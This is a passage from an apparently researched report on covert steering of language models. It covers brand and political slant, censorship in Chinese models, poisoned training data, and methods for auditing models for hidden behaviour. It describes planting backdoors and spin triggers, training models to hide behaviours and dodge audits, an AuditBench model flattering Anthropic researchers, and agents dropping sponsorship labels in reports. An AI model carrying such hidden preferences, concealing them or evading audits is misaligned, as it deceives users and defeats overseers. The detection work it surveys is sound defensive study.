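change in sales share = steering effect × (P(buys | recommended) − P(buys | not recommended))

Suppose steering raises the share of answers that recommend Ostrel headphones by 15 percentage points. If half the shoppers who receive that recommendation buy Ostrel, and a tenth of other shoppers do, Ostrel's share of sales rises by 0.15 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.06, or 6 points. These purchase rates are invented, and real ones would vary by product. People would probably follow advice about a laptop less readily than advice about a free e-book. The Princeton experiments covered a single session and a single type of product, so they can't show whether trust in a chatbot grows or fades with repeated use.

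Most earlier research on persuasion by language models used questionnaires about political and social opinions, so it doesn't supply the missing purchase rates either.

### Agents that buy on someone's behalf

An AI agent that makes purchases removes the shopper's judgement from the formula. If the agent buys whatever it ranks first, the bracket equals one, and a 15-point steering effect becomes a 15-point change in sales. The model doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the customer may not see any sales talk that could make them suspicious.

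Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested AI shopping agents in a mock online shop. Each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and bought one. The team randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

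Some of these quirks depend on how people set up the agent. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning effort.

The agents in the mock shop were less likely to buy a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one tagged "Overall Pick". Labels therefore seem to affect agents more than they affected the Princeton readers. The penalty on sponsored products protects customers from open advertising, but it also gives sellers a reason to seek unlabeled influence. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which the penalty weakened when the agent's instructions said it worked for a booking platform, so the protection is not guaranteed.

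A planted preference could go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between agents. When given no particular requirements, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Replacing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release substantially changed which products it bought. A seller who saw sales jump by 15 points after a model update would have no particular reason to suspect tampering.

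Agents already encounter real adverts, though rarely. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and found evidence of advertising on 0.57%. Of the 6,499 adverts the tools returned, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored. The agent receives even those labels only as text, and can leave them out when it reports to the user.

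The researchers propose attaching a standard advertising notice to each paid item, which the user's software would display regardless of what the model wrote. This would help with adverts that come through tools, but it would not reveal a preference in the agent's own weights, because the tool's results would contain no paid item to mark.

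## Ideological slant in shared models

The methods that make a model favour a brand also work for political views, as the experiments with slanted answers about Joe Biden showed. Outside the laboratory, researchers have also found strong political slants in open-weight models that anyone can download, but they can seldom establish whether anyone intended the slant, or who did.

Political slant is harder to trace than product placement because there may be no sale, and so no payment to follow. The slant could come from a government, a company's owner, a hobbyist with strong opinions, or ordinary text on the web. It is also harder to measure. A laboratory can test how well Ostrel's headphones reproduce sound, but people who disagree about politics also disagree about what counts as a balanced answer on a subject such as Taiwan.

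### Propaganda as a service

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, described a business they called "propaganda-as-a-service". A customer would choose a trigger, such as the name of a politician or company, and a spin, such as praise or insult. The supplier would then train a model to apply the spin whenever the trigger came up and to behave normally otherwise. During training, a second model would score the tone of the output and push it in the chosen direction, so the supplier would not need slanted writing about the target. The method could therefore promote a new product or an unknown candidate.

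The main tests used a 140-million-weight model that summarised BBC news articles. When the researchers inserted the trigger word into the articles, the original model wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time and the altered one 65.3%. Without the trigger, the altered model's rate was 40.3%. A score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only slightly, from 41.7 to 40.2. Both the word "Mercedes" and the name of an invented person worked as triggers.

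One article was about Livingston, a Scottish town with a history of shale mining. The original model described it as a small town with some of the last mining communities. A version with positive spin described strong optimism about the future, and a version with negative spin said local people were disappointed by a lack of progress. A reader who saw only one of these descriptions would have little reason to object to it.

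Part of the spin also passed to models that other people trained. Adding the altered model's summaries to a clean dataset raised the rate of positive summaries by 12.5 points in a model trained on that dataset. If a victim downloaded the altered summariser and trained it further on clean news summaries, only 3.6 points of the increase remained. Further training on the same kind of task also removed most of the planted behaviour in the later McDonald's experiments.

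The paper is now mainly of historical interest. Each of its models did one narrow job, and it left whether spun text persuades anyone to future studies. Someone who wanted the same result today could skip the elaborate training method and ask a chatbot to write slanted training examples, as the AutoPoison team did two years after the paper.

### A disputed reference point

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could calculate a steering effect because they had the unaltered model. Someone studying a released model often doesn't. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1 model once, so no version exists that had the same training without political restrictions. The tester has to choose another reference for comparison, and that choice can change the measured effect.

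In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
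|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Suppose a refusal counts as favouring the Chinese government. There are then at least three ways to work out the Chinese models' steering effect:

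- against American models on the same requests: 86.1 − 22.9 = 63.2 points
- against the same Chinese models on foreign requests: 86.1 − 24.0 = 62.1 points
- against the American models' own gap between China and elsewhere: 62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 points

Each calculation relies on a disputable assumption. Using American models as the reference treats their behaviour as normal, although they too are more reluctant when a request concerns China. Comparing a model with itself avoids that problem but assumes that a petition in Beijing deserves the same answer as one in Atlanta. A developer might object that the petitioner in Beijing faces more danger. All three figures are large enough to show a slant whichever calculation is used, but the choice could matter if the slant were smaller.

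Whether a refusal favours the government is also debatable. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support for it. They seem to refuse requests for political organising in general, which matches earlier research on what Chinese censors remove from social media. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They were not misclassifying criticism as organising, because three of the four models labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time when the team asked them to classify the requests instead.

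The same models gave evasive answers, such as directing the user to official channels, 23% of the time in Chinese and 2% of the time in English. An auditor who counted only outright refusals would have missed this slant and judged the models much more helpful than they were.

Liu and colleagues could not distinguish restrictions in the weights from filters that a provider adds when it hosts a model. The distinction matters for the placement condition because downloading a model's weights does not include the filters on a company's servers. The two small open-weight models also refused more when a request concerned China, but the published figure averages a Chinese model and an American one.

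### Censorship that comes with the download

DeepSeek R1 provides better evidence that restrictions can be built into a model's weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 avoided politically sensitive questions about China even when people ran it without DeepSeek's servers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as unsafe.

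R1 answered 97.3% of these prompts with a scripted, positive statement about China and declined to answer the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always belonged to China and that reunification will surely come. It also skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes before an answer. The team kept only prompts that had already triggered censorship, so these percentages don't measure how often users encounter it.

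The study needed the comparison with American models to distinguish political censorship from ordinary safety training. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored around 83% of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, since many of them asked for something harmful. R1's refusals on that list would therefore not have been enough to show political censorship.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's restrictions also pass to models distilled from it. The Gibble advertisements passed similarly from teacher to student. A deployer could therefore adopt a small model that has the slant but whose name mentions neither DeepSeek nor China.

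Some models give false answers instead of evasive ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, and a user who didn't already know the name would have no sign that anything was missing.

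### Government tests and newer models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and reported that they echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. This ratio alone doesn't show how common such narratives were in either group's responses.

In December 2025, CAISI published results by language for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers to questions in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. A British shop testing the model in English would therefore see little of the slant that its Chinese-speaking customers might encounter. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in September, so the two sets of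 scores are not comparable.

The US commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results with the comment that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This political context doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the tests count only Chinese government narratives, so they can't show whether American models repeat those of the American government.

Some later official evaluations left the subject out. The published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April, cover capability and cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse but has no section on political censorship. For 2026 models, the experiment with matching cities therefore offers more evidence on ideological slant than either evaluation.

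American models can also reproduce other countries' restrictions. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. Working from Australia, the testers asked for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about the five freer ones.

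Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick produced every requested flyer criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but refused all five about Xi Jinping. One refusal was on the grounds that criticising leaders could be sensitive or illegal in China, although neither Meta nor the user was there. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so developers can avoid this behaviour.

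### A slant that its maker announced

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Perplexity said publicly what it had done and why, and chose a name that refers to the year of American independence.

R1 1776 meets three of the four conditions for covert steering. Someone deliberately shifted the model's answers, and the shift is in the weights. It fails the condition of being covert because Perplexity disclosed the change, so anyone who read the announcement knew about it. But the next person to share the model could leave out that explanation, just as they could leave out a sponsorship label.

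The case also shows that measurements of slant depend on the reference model. R1 1776 shows a large shift away from the Chinese government's position when compared with the original R1, but if the reference is an American model, the original R1 is slanted and Perplexity removed the slant. Supporters and critics could accept the same test results and still disagree about which model was neutral. Testers can check facts directly, such as whether Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, without settling that disagreement.

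### State media in the training data

A model can also absorb a government's views without its developer intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public dataset for training models, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the dataset.

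To test the effect of such text, the team continued pre-training Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese text, including a random sample from CulturaX, also had some effect, but less than the scripted articles. After much more of this training, the model answered that China is not an autocracy and cited "people's democracy".

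This experiment has a proper reference model, so it shows that state media can change a model's answers, though not how much of the slant in any commercial model came from state media. A short period of extra training on scripted news also differs from training on the same articles mixed in with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it.

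Some groups may already be trying to slant models through their training data. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of articles, more than human readers seem to need. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined how much of this material had reached Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that supplies training data for many models and adds roughly two billion pages a month. It held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

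DFRLab then tested whether propaganda had reached a finished model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, the opening sentence of a known article and let the model continue. The results varied widely by source:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| RT, a Russian state outlet: article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
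| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms: ordinary web pages | Empty shells in the pages checked | No |
| Glassbridge: press release for a Chinese state broadcaster | Yes | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation: its news site | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Pravda network | Roughly 40,000 English articles | Not testable, as most appeared after the model's data ends in December 2023 |

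Luck and web design explain some of these differences. Common Crawl saves a page's HTML without running its scripts, and most Glassbridge pages need a script to display their text. The Doppelgänger pages did not have this problem, but Meta may have filtered them out. A model may therefore have learned nothing from these sites, even if thousands of their pages were archived.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future answers. The evidence supports the first claim for the RT article and the press release, but the second is a forecast. A developer may discard a text that an archive contains, and a model can memorise a text without expressing its opinions in other answers. Llama could, for example, complete RT's article when prompted with its first sentence but describe the story as false when a user asks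 about it. Showing that a text changed the opinions a model expresses would require comparing training with and without that text, as Waight and colleagues did.

DFRLab also cites the experiments with 250 planted documents. Unlike the gibberish in those experiments, a false story about Ukraine has to compete with other reporting, although DFRLab notes that the laboratory claims received little non-Russian coverage.

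Advertisers can use the same route. Glassbridge firms also circulate paid press releases, and Llama could supply a company's phone number and web address when given its name. Llama was recalling these details rather than recommending the company, but this still shows that promotional text from such a network can get through a large developer's filters.

### Whether slanted answers change political views

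Experiments suggest that a short exchange with a slanted model can move people's stated opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side, which changed both what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

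In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot to consult on political topics and on how to divide a public budget. People who used a slanted chatbot were significantly more likely to move towards its position, even when that position clashed with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected.

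A model may persuade people without being instructed to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, GPT-4 or the open-weight Llama 3 over five exchanges. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, although nobody had asked the models to support a candidate. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to testing a slant in the weights, since the models' answers came from their ordinary training.

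All three studies measured opinions soon after the exchange, through survey answers that had no consequences for the participant, so they can't show that anyone later voted differently. None used weights that someone had altered for a political purpose, so they have the same limitation as the bookshop experiments. Repeated use might matter more than a single conversation, or people might learn to discount a chatbot whose politics they recognise.

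A refusal could also affect politics without persuading anybody. If a model helps with petitions in one country but not in another, some people there will take longer or give up.

### Propaganda, compliance or by-product

American officials and policy groups often describe the slant in Chinese models as deliberate propaganda. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says DeepSeek's model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". *Red Lines* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the party treats such systems as tools of political control.

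The best evidence for this view is unrequested material in the models' answers. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes Estonian tests in which DeepSeek, asked about atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A company that only wanted to avoid trouble could have left that sentence out. But a model trained on large amounts of official text might also have produced it without instruction.

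Legal compliance explains the refusals more simply. Pan and Xu describe Chinese rules from 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and certain services to pass a security assessment before public release. Developers risk a penalty if they restrict too little but mainly annoy users if they restrict too much, which could explain why models refuse even harmless criticism. Of the four Chinese models in the study, the only one that predated the rules had the lowest refusal rate. The gap between Chinese and other models also narrowed on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove the law caused the difference, and the older model's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate.

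A company can comply with a law and spread propaganda at the same time, if propaganda is the law's purpose. Under the definition of steering, the company's motive matters less than its knowledge. A developer that trains a model to give an official answer intends the shift, even if it would rather not make it. Whether the steering is covert depends on what the developer tells users. The Chinese rules are public, but a customer of a foreign shop that runs the model under its own name would have no reason to look them up.

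A more innocent explanation is that models inherit the slant from their training data. This fits the finding that their output about the Chinese government is more favorable in Chinese than in English. But a planted slant has "built-in plausible deniability", as Bjarnason points out in *Poisoning for propaganda*, because outsiders without the training data can't tell it from an inherited one. He also says many open-weight models have probably been compromised without their makers noticing, but gives no example.

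Others doubt that any model could be neutral. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The portrayals varied with the model's region and the language of the question, and American models differed significantly among themselves over progressive values. If every model has a slant, demanding neutrality may only replace one group's preferences with another's, and disclosure becomes the more realistic aim. Developers and deployers may have to disclose slant voluntarily, because consumer law has limited reach over political speech.

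That argument is persuasive for contested values but weaker for facts and for unequal treatment. A model that invents a career for a Nobel laureate is wrong by any political standard, and disclosing the error would be a poor substitute for correcting it. For contested values, a model card could name the topics on which the developer trained the model to refuse or to follow a set position, the law or policy behind each restriction, and the languages in which the developer tested the model. This would be more useful than a statement that all models have biases, because the kitchen shop could then decide whether a restriction mattered to its customers before offering the model's answers under its own name.

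## How hard it is to detect

Few people in the bookshop experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them, so a shop can't rely on its customers to report a slanted model, and someone has to test for it. A tester who knows which brand to suspect and has a copy of the unaltered model can find a large slant with a few hundred answers. Without that knowledge, finding a small or rarely triggered slant can take millions of answers. Examining the model's weights can narrow the search, but researchers have trained models to pass such examinations.

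### How many answers a tester needs

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. To measure a steering effect this way, the tester compares the suspect model's answers with the reference model's. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly:

n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the reference model's rate of recommending the brand and p₁ is the suspect model's, so p₁ − p₀ is the steering effect. The square brackets contain the variation that chance would produce, which is greatest when a model recommends the brand about half the time. z_α/2 sets how strong the evidence must be before the tester flags the suspect model, and is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% risk of flagging an unsteered model. z_β sets the chance of detecting a steered model, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance.

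Suppose steering raises a brand's share of recommendations from 20% to 25%:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The tester needs about 1,090 answers from each model. Detecting Ostrel's rise from 20% to 35% would take only about 135. Smaller effects require many more answers because the formula squares the steering effect. Detecting a slant confined to headphones for running, which averaged only 1.5 points in the earlier example, would take about 11,500 per model. The questions should also vary in wording, because a thousand answers to one question show only how the model responds to that question.

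The tester may not know which brand to suspect. Testing one brand in each of 1,000 product categories, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would produce about 50 false alarms from a clean model. A Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005% per test. z_α/2 then rises to 4.06 and n to about 3,300 per category per model, or more than six million answers. At five seconds per answer, one computer would take over a year.

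Checking ten brands in every category would add little to the total number of answers needed. The tester can count all ten brands in the same answers, and the stricter correction for 10,000 tests raises n only to about 4,060. The total is large mainly because the tester has to ask about so many kinds of product.

Rare triggers cause a different problem. If steering appears on a share q of prompts, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random prompts is:

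P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. One triggered answer would be enough to catch a model that recommended a nonexistent shop, as the Gibble models did, but a single recommendation of a real kettle looks normal. Collecting 1,090 answers in which the trigger was present would take about 11 million random prompts for each model.

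Broad, large slants are much easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic ideological bias the least worrying kind of deliberate tampering because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A large effect shows up in a small sample. In the matching-cities experiment, a few dozen answers would be enough to reveal the Chinese models' much higher refusal rate for requests set in China. A sample that size would not reveal a slant of a few points, or one that appears only in a language the tester doesn't use.

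### Testing without a reference model

These calculations assume that the tester has the model from which someone made the suspect. A tester without it has to compare the suspect with some other model, and the result then mixes two things:

measured difference = steering effect + ordinary difference between the models

Models can differ widely in which products they choose even without steering. In the mock online shop described earlier, two models with no sign of tampering differed by about 20 percentage points in how often they chose one Fitbit watch. If steering accounted for 5 points of a gap that size, comparing the two models would not reveal it. Collecting more answers would measure the total gap more precisely but would not show how much of it came from steering.

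Comparing a suspect model with several unrelated models helps a little, because it shows how much models normally vary. A slant far outside that range deserves investigation, but a sponsor can evade this test by keeping the slant within it.

### Asking the model

An auditor can also question a model in conversation and follow up on anything odd. AI agents now do this automatically. Unlike a human team, an agent can repeat an audit without remembering the answer from earlier attempts, so researchers can compare auditing methods.

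Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, to test how well hidden behaviours can be detected. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

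With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It reliably found behaviours that appeared in everyday answers, including self-promotion. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. This tool used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Giving the agent the same ability without the ready-made text made no difference, partly because the agent often didn't use it.

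The agent's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to expose. The hardest models to expose learned from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone planting a product preference would probably use example conversations too, as most of the brand experiments did.

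One of the hidden behaviours had a trigger that a tester might never think of. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. However, both versions had only the weaker training against confessing. The same method might make a slanted Alder-Kitchen generate customers who mention a particular supermarket.

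The agent achieved these success rates under favourable conditions, with ten guesses and the information that there was something to find. Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits failed to detect a narrow hidden loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it served, and seldom detected it even when the auditor did.

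### Spotting the advert in the answer

A classifier that recognises advertising could check each answer as the model writes it. The auditor wouldn't need to know the brand or have a reference model, but would need example adverts to train the classifier. Real adverts might look different from those examples.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how much that matters. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a chatbot answers using documents it has looked up.) They trained seven classifiers on answers from four search chatbots. Other researchers had used language models to insert adverts into nearly half of these answers. Heineking and colleagues then created new adverts for the same products, using newer models for some of them. The new adverts came in four styles, either overt or covert and appealing to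 either emotion or reason.

Covert adverts that gave factual reasons were the hardest to detect. The table shows the share of adverts that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Original adverts | Covert, factual adverts written by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MPNet, judging sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| MiniLM, judging sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
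| ModernBERT, judging sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| BERT, labelling words | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, labelling words | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The simple classifiers at the top would run most easily on a phone, but they missed about half of these adverts. The best classifier's performance barely dropped. It labels each word as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these, and the team expected this finer detail to help when advertising is spread through an answer.

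Even this classifier would raise many false alarms if adverts were rare. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean answers. If one answer in 1,000 contained an advert, then among 100,000 answers it would catch nearly all of the 100 adverts but also flag about 200 clean answers, and someone would have to read all of the roughly 300 flagged answers to tell them apart.

A steered model could also favour a brand without writing anything like these adverts. The researchers made theirs by adding a promotional passage to a finished answer, and a classifier can learn to spot the addition. But a model that puts Ostrel first in 35% of its lists instead of 20% may describe the headphones in the same words an unsteered model would use, so even a perfect advert classifier could miss the bias.

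### Looking inside one model

A white-box test also examines a model's weights or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It can look for a preference that hasn't yet shown up in an answer.

People can sometimes work out what a model is hiding without being told what to look for. The best-known demonstration is a blind audit run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. That objective was to exploit flaws in the process that scored the model's answers, which is very different from promoting products.

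Automated auditors have gained less from such tools. In AuditBench, some tools translated activations into words or split them into recognisable topics, while others altered them to make the model more forthcoming. On the models that were easiest to expose, one of these tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

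Sometimes the agent had the right clue but misread it. One tool showed that a model was processing ideas related to programming competitions, and the model's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The agent asked it general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating. In a shopping assistant, activations related to kettles would be even less suspicious, because an honest assistant helping someone choose a kettle would have them too. The tester would need to know how strongly an honest assistant's activations respond to each brand.

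### Comparing a fine-tune with its original

Someone who has both a fine-tune and its original can compare them to look for what the fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaged the difference between the models' activations over the first few tokens, and translated it into words. They also added an amplified version of the difference to the fine-tune's activations, which made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

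An AI agent used these results to guess the purpose of 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to each pair of models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of the fine-tuned models. An agent limited to ordinary questions identified 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The first agent got the details right for only about 30% of the models.

One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A person reading those lists could not have detected the preference, but the agent identified it from the model's activations without asking the model any questions. The auditor needs only the original model for this test, not the training data or a suspected beneficiary.

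The traces were clear because each model had trained on one narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in even a tenth as much unrelated text, the traces became much weaker, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace. This seriously limits how well the method would work on Alder-Kitchen. Its activations would probably point to cooking, which the model card already mentions, and a few slanted conversations about pans could easily go unnoticed among thousands of honest ones.

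Comparing the weights directly avoids the need to run text through the models. For each of the matrices (tables of weights) through which a layer passes on its results, the tester subtracts the original from the fine-tune and breaks the difference into simpler parts:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a pattern of internal activity that the change responds to, uᵢ is what the change then adds to the model's calculation, and σᵢ is the strength of the response. If training taught a model to bring up whales, one of the strongest uᵢ should point towards words such as "whale". The tester converts each uᵢ into a ranked list of words and reads the top of the list.

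In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared this approach with activation differences and with a simpler comparison of the two models' token probabilities. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One model brought up whales whenever a user asked about classical music, and another took a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. Both resemble commercial steering because an ordinary question can trigger them. They also trained a version of each backdoored model to behave like the original model on prompts without the trigger.

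The best weight comparison ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Simply comparing token probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but it and the activation comparison mostly failed on the versions trained to evade detection. Weight comparison still worked on those, but it failed when the team rearranged the model's internal units without changing its behaviour, or trained only parts of the network that the method doesn't examine. No method withstood every attempt at evasion, so a tester should use at least one method of each kind.

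A real auditor would also find the word lists harder to interpret than the scores suggest. The researchers knew to look for "whale", but someone checking a kitchen assistant would have to decide whether a brand of pan belonged on the list. That judgment could easily be wrong. The team's control models were trained on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers, and they still produced some of the same apparent warning signs.

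### Searching for the trigger

Backdoor scanners try to recover the trigger, the word or phrase that sets off a planted behaviour. One from Microsoft, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text freely, since it may repeat poisoned examples it memorised during training. The scanner then looks for repeated phrases and tests which of them affect the model in unusual ways. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

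The scanner works mainly on fixed phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and that it was tested only on models with at most 14 billion weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's starting point on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the planted topic. A trigger such as "any question about headphones" would probably be just as hard to recover, since it has no fixed wording for the model to memorise.

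Khilar's own method never runs the suspect model. It measures how strongly the changed weights respond to each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with several clean fine-tunes of the same original:

standard score = (response in the suspect − average response in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes

The comparison is essential because all fine-tunes of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. When Khilar trained models to keep the method's score low, it found none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. All the models were small, with about half a billion weights or fewer. Khilar also cites earlier research in which a weights-only test for poisoned adapters scored a perfect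 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

Auditors often have no clean version of the model to compare against. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models to test what auditors can detect without one. They assumed the auditor knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no training data or reference model. Their most successful method was simply to add each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 test prompts and rank the tokens by how often they set off the behaviour.

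The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included it among the candidate tokens, and testing that many tokens on 150 prompts takes about 3.6 million answers. Some models also misbehaved in response to so many random tokens that the real trigger didn't stand out.

The hardest case in the collection was a negative slant against Elon Musk, triggered by any discussion of him. The slant appeared in 55–100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Because there was no special trigger token, Hughes and colleagues conclude that an auditor would already have to suspect that Musk was the target. A slant for or against a brand would pose the same problem.

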